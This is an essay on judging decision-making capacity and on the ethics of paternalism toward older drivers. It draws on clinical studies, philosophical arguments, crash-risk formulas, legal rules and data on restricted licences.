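Clinicians often fail to notice that a patient lacks capacity. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 people in hospital with acute illnesses, which estimated that as many as 48% lacked it. Seventy-two of the patients were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice, and another 71 refused to take part or did not speak English. Researchers interviewed the remaining 159 and judged that about 50 lacked capacity. They seem to have reached 48% by assuming that incapacity was as common among the 71 as among the 159 they interviewed. Without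 that assumption, they could be sure only that about 40% of the 302 lacked capacity.

The medical teams had recognised incapacity in 12 of the 50. Some of the others may have agreed to treatment, which would have given nobody a reason to question their capacity. But Appelbaum says doctors can miss incapacity even in patients who refuse recommended treatment.

Doctors make mistakes in both directions when they judge capacity. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 patients admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne, Switzerland. Thirty-eight were plainly unable to consent, and a senior psychiatrist judged that 14 of the others also lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians identified eight of those 14 (57%). Of the patients the psychiatrist considered capable, they wrongly judged 3.5%, or about five people, to be incapable. A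 questionnaire designed to assess capacity identified only five of the 14.

These figures depend on the psychiatrist's opinion being correct. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* notes that capacity has no gold-standard test, but researchers can check whether doctors agree with one another. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five experienced doctors watched filmed interviews with 45 older people, 29 of whom had mild Alzheimer's disease, and judged whether each person could consent to treatment.

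Their agreement had a kappa of 0.14, which Appelbaum describes as no better than chance. Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two doctors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two doctors assess the same patients and each finds that half lack capacity. They would agree on 50% of patients by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean that they agreed on 57%.

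When researchers gave doctors explicit legal standards, similar to the four abilities, kappa rose to 0.46. In the same example, the two doctors would agree on 73% of patients. This is a large gain from a simple change, but they would still disagree on more than a quarter.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment is a more structured interview, lasting about 20 minutes, that covers the patient's own illness and the treatment on offer. The interviewer scores each answer as adequate (2 points), partially sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a version in which patients can score up to 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. Different interviewers tend to give similar scores, but the clinician has to combine the scores with everything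 else known about the patient to judge whether the patient has capacity.

The choice of pass marks can change the result for many people. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent* tested 37 people with the disease on their ability to consent to research. 84% failed on at least one ability when the pass marks were based on normal scores, compared with 62% when they were based on experts' judgements.

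Clinicians often use the Mini-Mental State Examination as a shortcut. It is a 30-point test of general mental function, with tasks such as saying where one is and counting back from 100 in sevens. People who score below 19 very probably lack capacity, while scores of at least 23 to 26, depending on the study, strongly suggest that a person has it. Scores in between are much less informative, and no single cut-off has both high sensitivity and high specificity. The test also includes nothing about the decision itself, so a woman who fails the counting task may still know clearly that she does not want her leg amputated.

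The presumption of capacity is correct for most older people. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites an analysis in which 2.8% of healthy older adults lacked capacity for medical decisions, compared with 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment and 44% of nursing home residents. The rates may differ for decisions about a car, but if they are similar, a car that treated mild cognitive impairment as proof of incapacity would be wrong about four in five drivers with the condition.

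### Should a riskier choice require more ability?

Appelbaum concludes that the woman may refuse the amputation if she has the four abilities, but that she should show a relatively high level of them because her life is at stake. Requiring more ability when more is at stake is called the sliding scale. A patient choosing between two equally good antibiotics would need far less ability.

The argument for the sliding scale is largely about policy. A doctor can wrongly overrule a patient who is able to decide, or defer to one who is not. When the stakes are low, deferring by mistake does little harm, so a low threshold gives people more freedom. When the patient may die, the same mistake can be irreversible. A single threshold for every decision would be too high for everyday choices, too low for dangerous ones, or both.

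*Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) compares the errors on a scale of ability from 0 to 100. Suppose a fixed threshold is 50, and the sliding scale lowers it to 30 for minor decisions and raises it to 70 for grave ones. A person who scores 40 may make a minor decision only under the sliding scale, while a person who scores 60 may make a grave decision only under the fixed threshold.

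Kim and Berens argue that a fixed threshold would wrongly deny a decision to a larger number of capable people than one that varies with the seriousness of the decision, because minor decisions are much more common. The advantage of a varying threshold may be smaller in practice, since doctors rarely assess anyone's capacity to choose a mild painkiller.

Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications, 22 of which supported a threshold for capacity that rises with the risk of the decision. Clinicians seem to apply such a threshold. In an experiment that Fogal and Schwan cite, clinicians watched a filmed interview with someone considering a trial of either a drug or brain surgery, and their judgements of capacity depended on how risky they thought the trial was. Clinicians who watched the same interview also disagreed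 considerably about capacity.

Critics object that the sliding scale lets assessors find incapacity whenever they dislike a choice. A doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish will often also think it is dangerous, and can then raise the threshold until the patient fails. Defenders reply that danger alone never proves incapacity, because the patient must also fall short in one of the decision-making abilities. This protects people who think clearly, since they pass wherever the threshold is set.

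It is less helpful to someone like Appelbaum's patient, whose confusion may place her near the threshold. Most accounts of the sliding scale don't specify how much ability each level of risk requires. If an assessor sets the standard only after hearing her refuse, it is hard to tell whether his disapproval influenced the standard.

A case in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study based on interviews with hospital psychiatrists, shows how much the estimated risk can affect a judgment of capacity. An assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to make her choke than the team had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other support may also have helped her, but if her abilities had not changed, the finding depended partly on how dangerous the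 team thought the food was.

A rival view keeps the threshold fixed and demands stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Twelve of the 41 publications took this position and rejected a sliding threshold. The reasoning can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that the patient has capacity, W the harm of overruling her if she has it, and H the harm of deferring to her if she does not. Deferring does less expected harm when p × W is greater than (1 − p) × H, that is, when

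p > H / (H + W)

If wrongly overriding the patient would be as harmful as wrongly deferring to her, the doctor should defer if he is more than 50% sure that she has capacity. If wrongly deferring would be nine times as harmful as wrongly overriding her, he should be more than 90% sure. When the risk is greater, he should check her capacity more carefully, perhaps with another interview or a second opinion, but she does not have to be any better at making decisions.

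A patient who is certainly, but only just, above the ordinary threshold may refuse the amputation if the threshold is fixed, but a sliding scale may prevent her from doing so. The fixed threshold therefore gives assessors less room to act on their dislike of a choice. But someone still has to set it, and its supporters have not agreed on where it should be.

The sliding scale also implies that a person could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Some critics call this incoherent, because both answers respond to the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with the example of a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether she is making breakfast or taking the entrance test for chef school, but a one-in-ten chance of failure matters much more in the test.

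This asymmetry could mislead families into questioning a father's capacity only if he insists on keeping his car, and accepting his agreement to stop driving without checking that he understands what he is agreeing to. Giving up driving can also do lasting harm, so his agreement deserves some scrutiny too.

### People who fail the test but still know what they want

Some people do well on all four abilities but still worry their doctors. The encyclopedia describes ten young women with anorexia who scored about as well as healthy people on the MacArthur interview. Most intended to keep losing weight, and they described being thin as more important than family, work or even life. Some critics want assessors to consider values that come from an illness, but this is hard to do without also condemning values that are merely unusual. *Unreasonable reasons* argues that assessors cannot avoid value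 judgements, although the official criteria look purely descriptive.

Other people fail the test but still have firm wishes. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they are too confused to make their own treatment decisions. In her view, what they care about now should carry more weight than instructions they wrote years earlier, and others should help them pursue it within reason. A man who cannot follow the results of his driving assessment may still care about visiting his wife's grave every Sunday. If he loses his car, someone else could drive him there.

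Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, go further and argue that some of these people do have capacity. They describe Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia and kidney disease who has stopped eating and taking her medicine. She says she wants no more procedures or tubes and just wants to go home. She cannot explain why she has a catheter in her chest, so her doctors find she lacks capacity. Her daughter consents to dialysis and a feeding tube, which require sedation and restraints. Mrs P later dislodges the tube.

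Navin and colleagues argue that Mrs P can have capacity without comparing all her treatments if she has an overriding objection to something they all involve, such as tubes. They call this burdens-based capacity. Similarly, a person who cannot bear to move house can reject every house for sale without looking at any of them. A patient can also have goals-based capacity if they have an overriding aim that treatment would defeat, such as dying naturally.

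Under one proposed set of safeguards, a patient refusing treatment must give the same reason consistently, understand in general terms how serious the consequences may be, and be free from pressure by others. The refusal must not result from a delusion or mental illness. If she can no longer explain how much the reason matters to her, her earlier statements or the way she has lived may show it.

These safeguards would prevent doctors from taking every refusal as final. Still, a patient who cannot grasp that a tube would stay in for only two days may be refusing something nobody has offered. The argument also covers only refusals of treatment, and would not easily extend to a man with dementia who insists on driving, because his driving could injure other people.

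Fogal and Schwan want to abandon the concept of decision-making capacity. They imagine two 40-year-olds, Hansel and Gretel, both with a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe, distrusts the doctors and refuses to have it amputated. Their decisions are equally complex and they are equally good at making them. But Hansel has other serious illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel would probably recover with treatment.

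Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel, and the sliding scale allows this by classing only Hansel as lacking capacity. Yet his decision is as much his own as hers is. The real reason for overruling him is that his limited ability to decide does not justify letting him run such a large risk. On this view, doctors must weigh his freedom against his welfare, and choose his welfare, before they can find that he lacks capacity. The finding therefore cannot justify that choice, and it also conceals it.

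One proposal would replace the yes-or-no finding with a graded measure of how well a person can decide. Doctors would then openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harm treatment might do, and fairness. Above a certain level of ability, the patient's decision would be final in practice.

This would make decisions easier to challenge, because a patient's family could dispute the doctors' estimate of the danger separately from the doctors' view of her thinking. However, people below that level could no longer rely on a finding of capacity to stop doctors from overruling them. Fogal and Schwan have not yet developed the measure or worked out how the law would have to change.

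### Supported decision-making

Disability-rights advocates object to letting an assessor decide who keeps the right to choose. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* describes the usual approach, in which only people with enough capacity can give legally valid consent. Under supported decision-making, people who have difficulty deciding get help and keep the legal right to decide, instead of having a substitute decision-maker choose for them. A supporter might explain the options in plain language, use pictures, allow more time or help the person express a preference.

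This approach is based partly on equality. Most people take advice on difficult decisions from friends, doctors or lawyers without being considered incapable. The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them access to support in using it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that states must not use poor decision-making skills as a reason to take away someone's legal capacity.

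The English Act requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before they treat that person as unable to do so. If the help fails, someone else decides in the person's best interests. The UN committee rejects this last step. When nobody can establish what the person wants, it would instead have others act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

That standard is hard to apply to someone who has never been able to express a preference, or whose wishes change from hour to hour. It also leaves a difficult question about someone like Hansel, who has clear wishes and may die because of them. Respecting his will could mean letting him refuse, even if his refusal comes partly from paranoia.

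Support for an older driver could include going through the road test report with him, working out what taxis would cost, and helping him try a month without the car before he decides. The helper would often be a relative, who might influence his decision without meaning to. A daughter frightened by his driving may exaggerate how good the buses are, and one who would have to drive him everywhere may play down the danger.

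## May a person who can decide for themselves still be stopped?

A patient with capacity may refuse an amputation, even unwisely, because her own leg and life are at stake. A driver's decision also affects people who had no part in it. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict a person's freedom against their will only "to prevent harm to others", never merely for that person's own good. Philosophers call this the harm principle.

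Mill presented the harm principle as one simple principle, but Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, counts at least two: that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason to interfere with someone, and that the person's own good never is. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, so each needs its own defence.

A person with capacity may accept risks to herself, but not on behalf of other people. A man who fully understands his poor road test result and drives anyway is as dangerous to a stranger at a bus stop as an equally bad driver who has forgotten the test. Neither the stranger nor a grandchild in the man's back seat has accepted that danger.

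### How much danger to others is enough?

Every driver endangers other people a little, so the mere existence of a risk can't justify stopping anyone. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to have others impose risks on us would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that a rights-based ethics can't treat such risks as insignificant. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016), philosophers widely treat ordinary driving as the standard example of a permissible risk and drunk driving as the standard example of an impermissible one. The limit on permissible risk must lie somewhere between the two.

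Canadian heart specialists have put a number on it. Their formula, which appears in the British Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Driven to despair*, estimates the yearly risk that a driver with heart disease will kill or injure someone else:

risk of harm = TD × V × SCI × Ac

TD is the share of the person's time spent driving, and V reflects how much damage the vehicle tends to do. SCI is the yearly chance of sudden collapse, and Ac is the chance that a collapse at the wheel kills or injures someone else, which the specialists put at 2%. A lorry driver (V = 1) who has recovered well from a heart attack has about a 1% chance of collapse in the next year and spends a quarter of his time driving. His risk of harm is 0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Canadian guidelines already let such drivers return to work, so the specialists took 1 in 20,000 as the level of risk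 that Canadians accept. A private motorist drives a less destructive vehicle (V = 0.28) for about 4% of the time, and reaches the same level only with a 22% yearly chance of collapse.

The Canadian Cardiovascular Society kept this limit in its 2023 guidelines, but conceded that it is arbitrary and that no licensing authority has put an acceptable level of risk into law. The limit reflects the level of risk people had tolerated, which doesn't show that they were right to tolerate it.

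The formula also has an odd consequence for people who drive little. A pensioner who drives for a quarter of an hour a day could have an 85% yearly chance of collapse and still be within the limit. Limiting yearly risk to others makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but few people would want someone that ill to drive at all. They seem to care about the danger of each trip as well as the yearly total. The formula also covers only sudden collapse, so it can't be applied directly to a man with dementia who drives a little worse on every trip.

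### Should young drivers have to meet the same limit?

In the Second European Working Group on Epilepsy and Driving's *Epilepsy and Driving in Europe* (2005), medical experts advising the European Union considered two kinds of limit. The first restricts how much a group of drivers adds to the whole population's risk:

A = P × (R − 1)

Here, P is the group's share of the population, R is how many times as likely its members are to crash as other people, and A is the resulting increase in risk for everyone. The experts proposed accepting an increase of 1%. They estimated that drivers with epilepsy made up 0.3% of the population, so the rule would allow each of them to be up to 4.3 times as likely to crash as other people. If a condition affected 3% of the population, the limit would be only 1.3 times. People with a common illness would therefore lose their licences at a level of individual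 risk that the rule allows for people with a rare one.

The experts thought this unfair and preferred to limit R directly. They looked at the risks society already accepts. By their figures, men under 25 had 7 times the accident rate of the comparison group, women under 25 had 3.2 times and people over 75 had 3.1 times. Driving at the legal alcohol limit doubled the rate. They concluded that a ratio of 3 to 6 could be acceptable for a driver with epilepsy. The gaps are smaller in Japanese figures reported by Medical Xpress (2024), and the oldest drivers have the highest ratio. The ratio was 1.22 for people with epilepsy who had been free of seizures for at least a year, 1.71 for men in their twenties and 2.69 for people aged 75 and over.

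This standard is surprisingly lenient when applied to dementia. *Patient Autonomy, Public Safety, and Drivers with Cognitive Decline* (Hoffman and Robertson, 2025) cites 1993 research in which people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 0.091 reported crashes a year, against 0.040 for similar people without it. The ratio, 2.3, is below the European limit. However, a group with this average may include a few very dangerous drivers among many safe ones. Some other studies found fewer crashes among people with dementia, probably because they or their families had cut down their driving.

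If danger to others justifies stopping an 80-year-old from driving, it also justifies stopping an equally dangerous 20-year-old. One reply is that new drivers get safer with practice, which they can't get if nobody lets them drive, whereas most dementias get worse. That justifies some patience with the young, although they still endanger other people while they learn. Another reply is that the ratio of 7 describes young men as a group, while an older man who fails a road test has shown how he himself drives. This is a good reason not to ban all young men or everyone over 75, but a 20-year-old who makes the same dangerous errors in the same test should have to stop too.

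A deeper weakness of comparisons with accepted risks is that society may accept a risk only because it hasn't found a tolerable way to remove it. The European experts, for example, described the extra danger from young and old drivers as unavoidable. Bhargava and Berkey argue that people must not use a means of travel that is significantly more dangerous to others when a safer one is equally available, works about as well and costs about the same. They think that if fully self-driving cars ever met those conditions, choosing to drive would be wrong for the same reason that driving drunk is. They would count even a 5% or 10% greater risk of death or serious injury as significant when spread over a large population.

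That argument would apply to a sober 40-year-old as much as to anyone older. Bhargava and Berkey count inconvenience as a burden, so by their argument a slightly risky old driver would not be wrong to drive in a village without buses, but could be wrong to drive in a town with a free door-to-door service. How much risk a person may impose therefore depends partly on what else she could do, so a single number can't set the limit.

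A strict limit may also achieve less than intended. When Belgium required two years without a seizure before a person could drive, neurologists there estimated that 70% of their patients who were legally barred from driving drove anyway. One American state cut its waiting period from twelve months to three without a significant rise in seizure-related crashes. The European experts thought people would be more likely to obey a rule they found reasonable.

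### The person's own good

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known defence of soft paternalism. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he thought preventing people from harming themselves was a good reason for a criminal ban when their choice was substantially less than voluntary, but never when it was voluntary enough. Capacity alone does not make a choice voluntary in this sense. A woman who is able to decide for herself may be relying on the wrong test result, or may drive only because her husband bullies her into it.

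Supporters of hard paternalism argue that a broken spine is as bad for a driver who chose the risk as for one who did not, so it seems strange for the state to care only about the second. People also act on passing desires and neglect distant consequences, even when nothing is wrong with their minds. And a serious crash could take away far more of a driver's freedom than losing a licence would. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism on the basis of its consequences, but only when seven conditions all hold.

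Pope also accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover interventions that are actually hard paternalism. A doctor could easily do this to an older driver. If the doctor can't believe that anyone would knowingly take such a risk, they may decide that the driver's choice can't have been voluntary, much as an assessor who dislikes a refusal may raise the standard for capacity. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) examines several other ways to draw the distinction, which is central to most arguments against paternalism.

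Even judged only by the driver's own good, the case for hard paternalism is weak for most older drivers. An 85-year-old who drove 3,000 miles a year and was ten times as dangerous as the average for her age would be in a fatal crash only about once in 420 years. Taking away her car would impose a certain loss to prevent that small risk. The case is stronger for someone who keeps fainting at the wheel, but such a person also endangers others, which is already a reason to stop him. Hard paternalism would make more difference to people who use dangerous machines alone, such as the man with a table saw in his garage.

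### The dignity of risk

Disability advocates object that keeping people safe can degrade them. The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term at the time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, and had visited services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, he found youth clubs whose organisers took disabled members to an unfamiliar part of the city and expected them to get home alone. In a workshop in Örebro, 15 deaf young men with intellectual disabilities operated heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

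Perske thought that constant protection smothered people and stopped them from developing, and he wrote of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". He also objected to double standards, such as some local governments requiring special wiring and an outside fire escape when a small group of disabled people moved into a house, but not when a family of the same size did. *What Du Bois and I Know about Dignity of Risk* (Garland-Thomson, 2022) interprets the risk he defended as the exercise of autonomy. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* describes the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of the self-determination movement.

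Dignity of risk has since been applied to the care of older people, where it is less suitable. Perske's young people could learn from their mistakes, but a man with advancing dementia probably won't become a better driver from near misses. He may still find it humiliating to be barred from every risk at once. Perske gave no injury figures for the workshops, and he asked only for a "prudent" share of risk, matched to what each person could do. The risks he described fell mostly on the people who took them. Dignity of risk is therefore a good argument against hard paternalism, but it gives little reason to let a driver endanger others, such as a neighbour's child who walks to school along his route.

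### Three drivers

Suppose an 87-year-old woman with brittle bones still drives well, but a collision that would bruise a younger driver could kill her. She poses no unusual danger to others, so the first half of Mill's principle gives no reason to stop her. Soft paternalism gives none either, because she knows the risk and has chosen freely. Only a hard paternalist could justify taking away her car, and he would have to show that a small chance of death outweighs the certain loss of the life she has chosen. Perske's argument supports leaving the decision to her.

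A 74-year-old man has had a stroke and often fails to notice things on his left, but he believes he sees perfectly well. He hasn't agreed to the risk of driving like this, because he doesn't know about it. Soft paternalism allows others to stop him long enough to explain the problem, perhaps by showing him a video of his road test. If he then understands, he can decide whether to risk his own safety. If the stroke has also left him unable to recognise the problem, soft paternalism could justify stopping him for as long as that lasts.

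A driver with dementia may dispute his test result because he lacks insight into his condition. Hoffman and Robertson cite a federal estimate that only 35% of older adults diagnosed with dementia know they have it. But the driver may also be right. Even when a patient lacks capacity, forcing medical treatment on him can destroy trust that he and his doctors will need later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same could happen when a family takes away a driver's keys.

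The third driver faints without warning about once a year. He understands his heart specialist's advice, accepts that he may die, and keeps driving. If he drives as much as the average motorist, his yearly risk of killing or injuring someone else is about 1 in 4,500 under the Canadian formula, more than four times the limit. His courage and his capacity to decide don't change that risk. The state may stop him under the harm principle if the risk is high enough and no gentler measure would reduce it sufficiently. But because he can decide for himself, others owe him an explanation and a chance to dispute the evidence, and he is more to blame than the man with the stroke if he keeps driving.

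### Having the final say and living by one's values

People often object to paternalism because it violates autonomy. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy, sovereignty and non-alienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has non-alienation to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine what happens.

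People who have the final say over their lives usually live closer to their own values, but not always. Suppose a retired nurse has always said that she would never put a child at risk. Her reactions are now slow, and she knows it. Every week she resolves to sell her car, then drives it to the shops the next day. If her son hides the keys, he brings her life closer to her values but takes away her final say. Enoch accepts that paternalism can have both effects on someone with a weak will, but he still counts taking away her final say as an offence against her autonomy.

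A widower might have the opposite experience. He freely gives up his car, then finds that he can't reach the chapel where he has played the organ for forty years. The decision was his, but his life no longer follows what he cares about. Hoffman and Robertson describe interviews with people with dementia in which losing the car disrupted the identities they had built around jobs, activities and caring for others. Some saw themselves as older once they had stopped driving.

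On Enoch's account, a person can rely on others without losing autonomy. A friend who drives the widower to chapel every Sunday restores much of what he lost. The same lift would not give the nurse back her final say, although her son could let her choose the date she stops driving and who gets the car.

Depression scores don't measure either loss directly. A person may be cheerful after being overruled or miserable after making her own decision. The LongROAD social participation scale comes closer to measuring non-alienation, but a person could have a busy social life and still miss the one activity that mattered most to her. To measure sovereignty, researchers would have to ask who made the decision and whether the driver could have refused.

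Even a score that recovers may be misleading. Enoch discusses adaptive preferences, as in the fable of the fox who stops wanting the grapes once he finds he can't reach them. A woman may report being satisfied with her life because she has stopped wanting to visit her sister. Enoch argues that autonomy is reduced when injustice has shaped such preferences, though he doesn't think all of them are suspect. So if the revocation was unfair, her contentment would be poor evidence that it did her no harm.

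### Is an age limit discrimination?

A rule that applies from a set age burdens safe older drivers and does not cover unsafe younger ones. Its defenders reply that age is a convenient proxy for ability. Gosseries, in *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*, accepts that such proxies can make sense when an authority must deal with large numbers of people. Age is also hard to fake, and using it can spare people intrusive tests and leaves less room for examiners' mistakes. The better age predicts ability, the easier it is to justify using it. Gosseries tentatively suspects that it predicts ability better in the young than in the old, because people's lives diverge as they age.

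A proxy can also be accurate for a bad reason. Gosseries notes that if a country kept girls out of school, being female would reliably predict a lack of the skills taught there, but using that fact against women could still be wrong. Similarly, if local roads and signs suit only younger drivers' eyesight, old age will predict poor driving partly because of how others built the roads.

Age differs from sex or race because most people are young at one time and old at another. A rule that restricts everyone at 75 may therefore treat people fairly equally over their whole lives, even though it treats them unequally today. Gosseries thinks this defence is incomplete, because restricting people's freedom needs a positive reason even when everyone eventually faces the same restriction. Compulsory retirement sometimes has such a reason, because it can free jobs for people who have had fewer opportunities.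 But taking away an older person's driving licence doesn't make one available to someone younger, so the case for doing it has to rest on safety.

Age is easier to defend as a reason to offer a quick, accurate test than as a reason to stop someone who hasn't failed one. An eye test takes an hour, whereas a ban would stop every driver of that age. If 5% of them were unfit, it would stop nineteen safe drivers for each unfit one. According to Cox, the British charity Age UK opposes treating older drivers differently without strong evidence that the measure would work and be proportionate to the risk. The Centre for Ageing Better, another British organisation, argues that any compulsory eye tests should start at 75, because eyesight declines more sharply nearer 80 than 70.

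American constitutional law requires much less. Hoffman and Robertson explain that a state may treat people differently by age or disability if the rule is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and courts accept safety as one. A rule about cognitive decline that happens to affect mostly older people is even harder to challenge, because unequal effects alone don't violate the Constitution's equal protection clause. Yet states rarely use this freedom. Only Illinois routinely requires older drivers to take a road test, and it now does so only from the age of 87.

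### Patient, doctor and state

American law leaves much of the decision to the driver. Most states have no law specifically about driving with cognitive impairment, according to Hoffman and Robertson, and people who notice symptoms can avoid a diagnosis by not seeing a doctor. In one survey, only four in ten adults said they would see a doctor as soon as they noticed signs of mild cognitive impairment. Drivers also have a financial reason not to disclose a diagnosis, because an insurer that learns of it may raise their premiums or refuse to cover them. Hoffman and Robertson found no clear duty to disclose a diagnosis in the common insurance policies they examined.

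Doctors in every state may report a dangerous driver, but only five states require them to. Federal privacy rules allow a report when the law requires it or when a doctor needs to avert a serious threat to safety. Even so, doctors often avoid giving an opinion. A spokesperson for one licensing agency described letters in which doctors wrote only that the patient was safe to drive if he could pass the driving test. In a survey, 66% of doctors were unsure whether patients had to tell their insurers about dementia, so some may assume that someone else already knows.

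In California, Lorraine Sullivan, an 85-year-old with dementia, steered into oncoming traffic, and her partner, William Powers, who was her passenger, died. His family sued Arthur Daigneault, the doctor who had treated her dementia for two years. The jury found him not liable because he had believed her dementia was too mild for the law to require him to report it. Families can also be taken to court for failing to stop a relative from driving.

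The state can revoke a driver's licence but often has little reason to look closely. One author's relative repeatedly drove into parked cars and mailboxes and received only tickets and gentle warnings. Another relative renewed her Massachusetts licence at 92 after passing an eye test. She leaned heavily on a walker in the licensing office, but nobody checked whether she could work the pedals.

Hoffman and Robertson propose that doctors who diagnose cognitive decline be required to refer the patient for a road test or a validated simulation, which the patient would have to repeat periodically. The doctor would tell the licensing agency which patients had refused or failed the test and what restrictions the examiner recommended. Doctors who followed these rules would be immune from lawsuits over their patients' crashes.

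This plan follows the harm principle fairly closely. A patient with capacity could refuse the test, but the authority that protects other road users would learn of the refusal. A diagnosis would lead to a driving test rather than automatic loss of a licence. The plan's main weakness is that patients may hide their symptoms. The European epilepsy experts noted that many patients don't tell their doctors about seizures, especially in countries where doctors must report them. If people with failing memories did the same, some dangerous drivers would go undetected, and people whose confusion has a treatable cause, such as a thyroid problem or a drug's side effects, would be diagnosed later.

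## Can risk be reduced without taking all control away?

The harm principle justifies stopping a dangerous person from driving only if no gentler measure would make him safe enough. One gentler measure is a restricted licence, which might let him drive only in daylight, only on slow roads, or only within a few miles of home. He then keeps operational control only on the permitted trips.

### Restricted licences and crashes

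American authorities seldom issue such licences to older people. *Older Driver Compliance With License Restrictions* (Joyce, Lococo and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of drivers aged 65 and over in four states. Fewer than 2% of these drivers had such a restriction in Virginia, and fewer than 1% in Florida, Iowa and Maryland. The most common restriction limited them to daylight driving, and roughly three-quarters of the restricted drivers were 80 or older.

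In three of the states, the researchers could compare the same drivers before and after the restriction began. The table gives crashes per 1,000 drivers a year.

| State and restriction | Before | After | Unrestricted older drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, daylight only | 23.1 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Iowa, speed, distance or type of road | 85.4 | 66.1 | 22.1 |
| Virginia, daylight only | 20.0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
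| Virginia, speed, distance or type of road | 68.8 | 78.7 | 19.5 |
| Maryland, any restriction | 73.0 | 17.1 | 18.7 |

Daylight restrictions alone made almost no difference. The drivers who received them had been crashing about as often as other people their age, and many had probably given up night driving already. Restrictions on speed, distance or type of road were given to much more dangerous drivers, whose crash rate fell 23% in Iowa and rose 14% in Virginia. Chance could easily explain either change, since the Iowa figures rest on only 38 crashes before the restriction and 36 after.

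The fall in Maryland is too large to be due to chance, although it is also based on few crashes (47 before and 10 after). But regression to the mean may explain part of it, as in the Ontario research on doctors' warnings, because some drivers come to an authority's attention through a crash.

A study from Washington State, summarised by Joyce and colleagues, shows how much a comparison group can change the apparent effect of driving restrictions. It followed 380 impaired drivers who had passed a special driving examination, about three-quarters of whom then had limits on where or when they could drive. Their crash rate fell by 54% after the examination, but the rate among matched drivers who had not taken it fell by 69%. The impaired drivers' crash rate was nearly twice that of the matched group before the examination and nearly three times as high afterwards.

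The most favourable results come from British Columbia. *An evaluation of crash risk among older drivers with restricted licenses* (Nasvadi, 2007) used insurance claims there to compare restricted and unrestricted drivers, and found that restricted drivers had a 13% lower risk of causing a crash. A later paper from the same project put the reduction at 11% after adjusting for age and sex, and found 51% fewer crashes with a daylight-only restriction. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Iowa and Virginia. The adjustment also did not account for how far people drove, so the restricted drivers may have crashed less often simply because they drove less.

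Restricted drivers in British Columbia also kept their licences for longer and went longer without causing a crash. This could mean that restrictions delay when people stop driving. However, nearly half of these drivers received their restriction after the study had begun, so they must still have been driving when they received it. People who had already stopped could not join the restricted group, which could make restricted drivers seem to keep driving for longer.

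Asbridge, Desapriya and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of restricted driver's licenses on crash risk for older drivers*, reviewed seven studies covering more than 2.1 million people and called the results "mixed, yet promising". Restricted licences seemed most effective for drivers with few health conditions and few restrictions, who probably need them least. Only one of the seven studies examined whether the licences helped people get around.

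Joyce and colleagues conclude that restricting drivers instead of suspending them does not pose an unacceptable safety risk. That conclusion depends on how much risk is acceptable. Drivers restricted by speed, distance or type of road still crashed three to four times as often as unrestricted older drivers after the limits were imposed. The European epilepsy experts thought a ratio between 3 and 6 could be tolerable.

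### Do drivers obey the limits, and do they mind them?

The times and places of crashes suggest that about 95% of restricted drivers in the American study were complying. This measure could miss many violations, because someone who drives home in the dark once a week is unlikely to crash on any one of those trips. Police records are even less useful. Virginia reported three citations among its restricted drivers in about three years, and officers told the researchers they were reluctant to fine an older person who might have forgotten the restriction.

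Drivers may forget their restrictions. In a North Carolina survey, only 65% of drivers with a daylight restriction, and 43% of those restricted to a certain distance from home, correctly reported having it. Restrictions on speed and area often go to people with cognitive impairment, who may be the least able to remember them. A car that tracks the time and its position could remind the driver of the restriction or prevent the driver from leaving the permitted area. Preventing the driver from leaving would be hard protection and would need an exception for emergencies, such as a drive to hospital.

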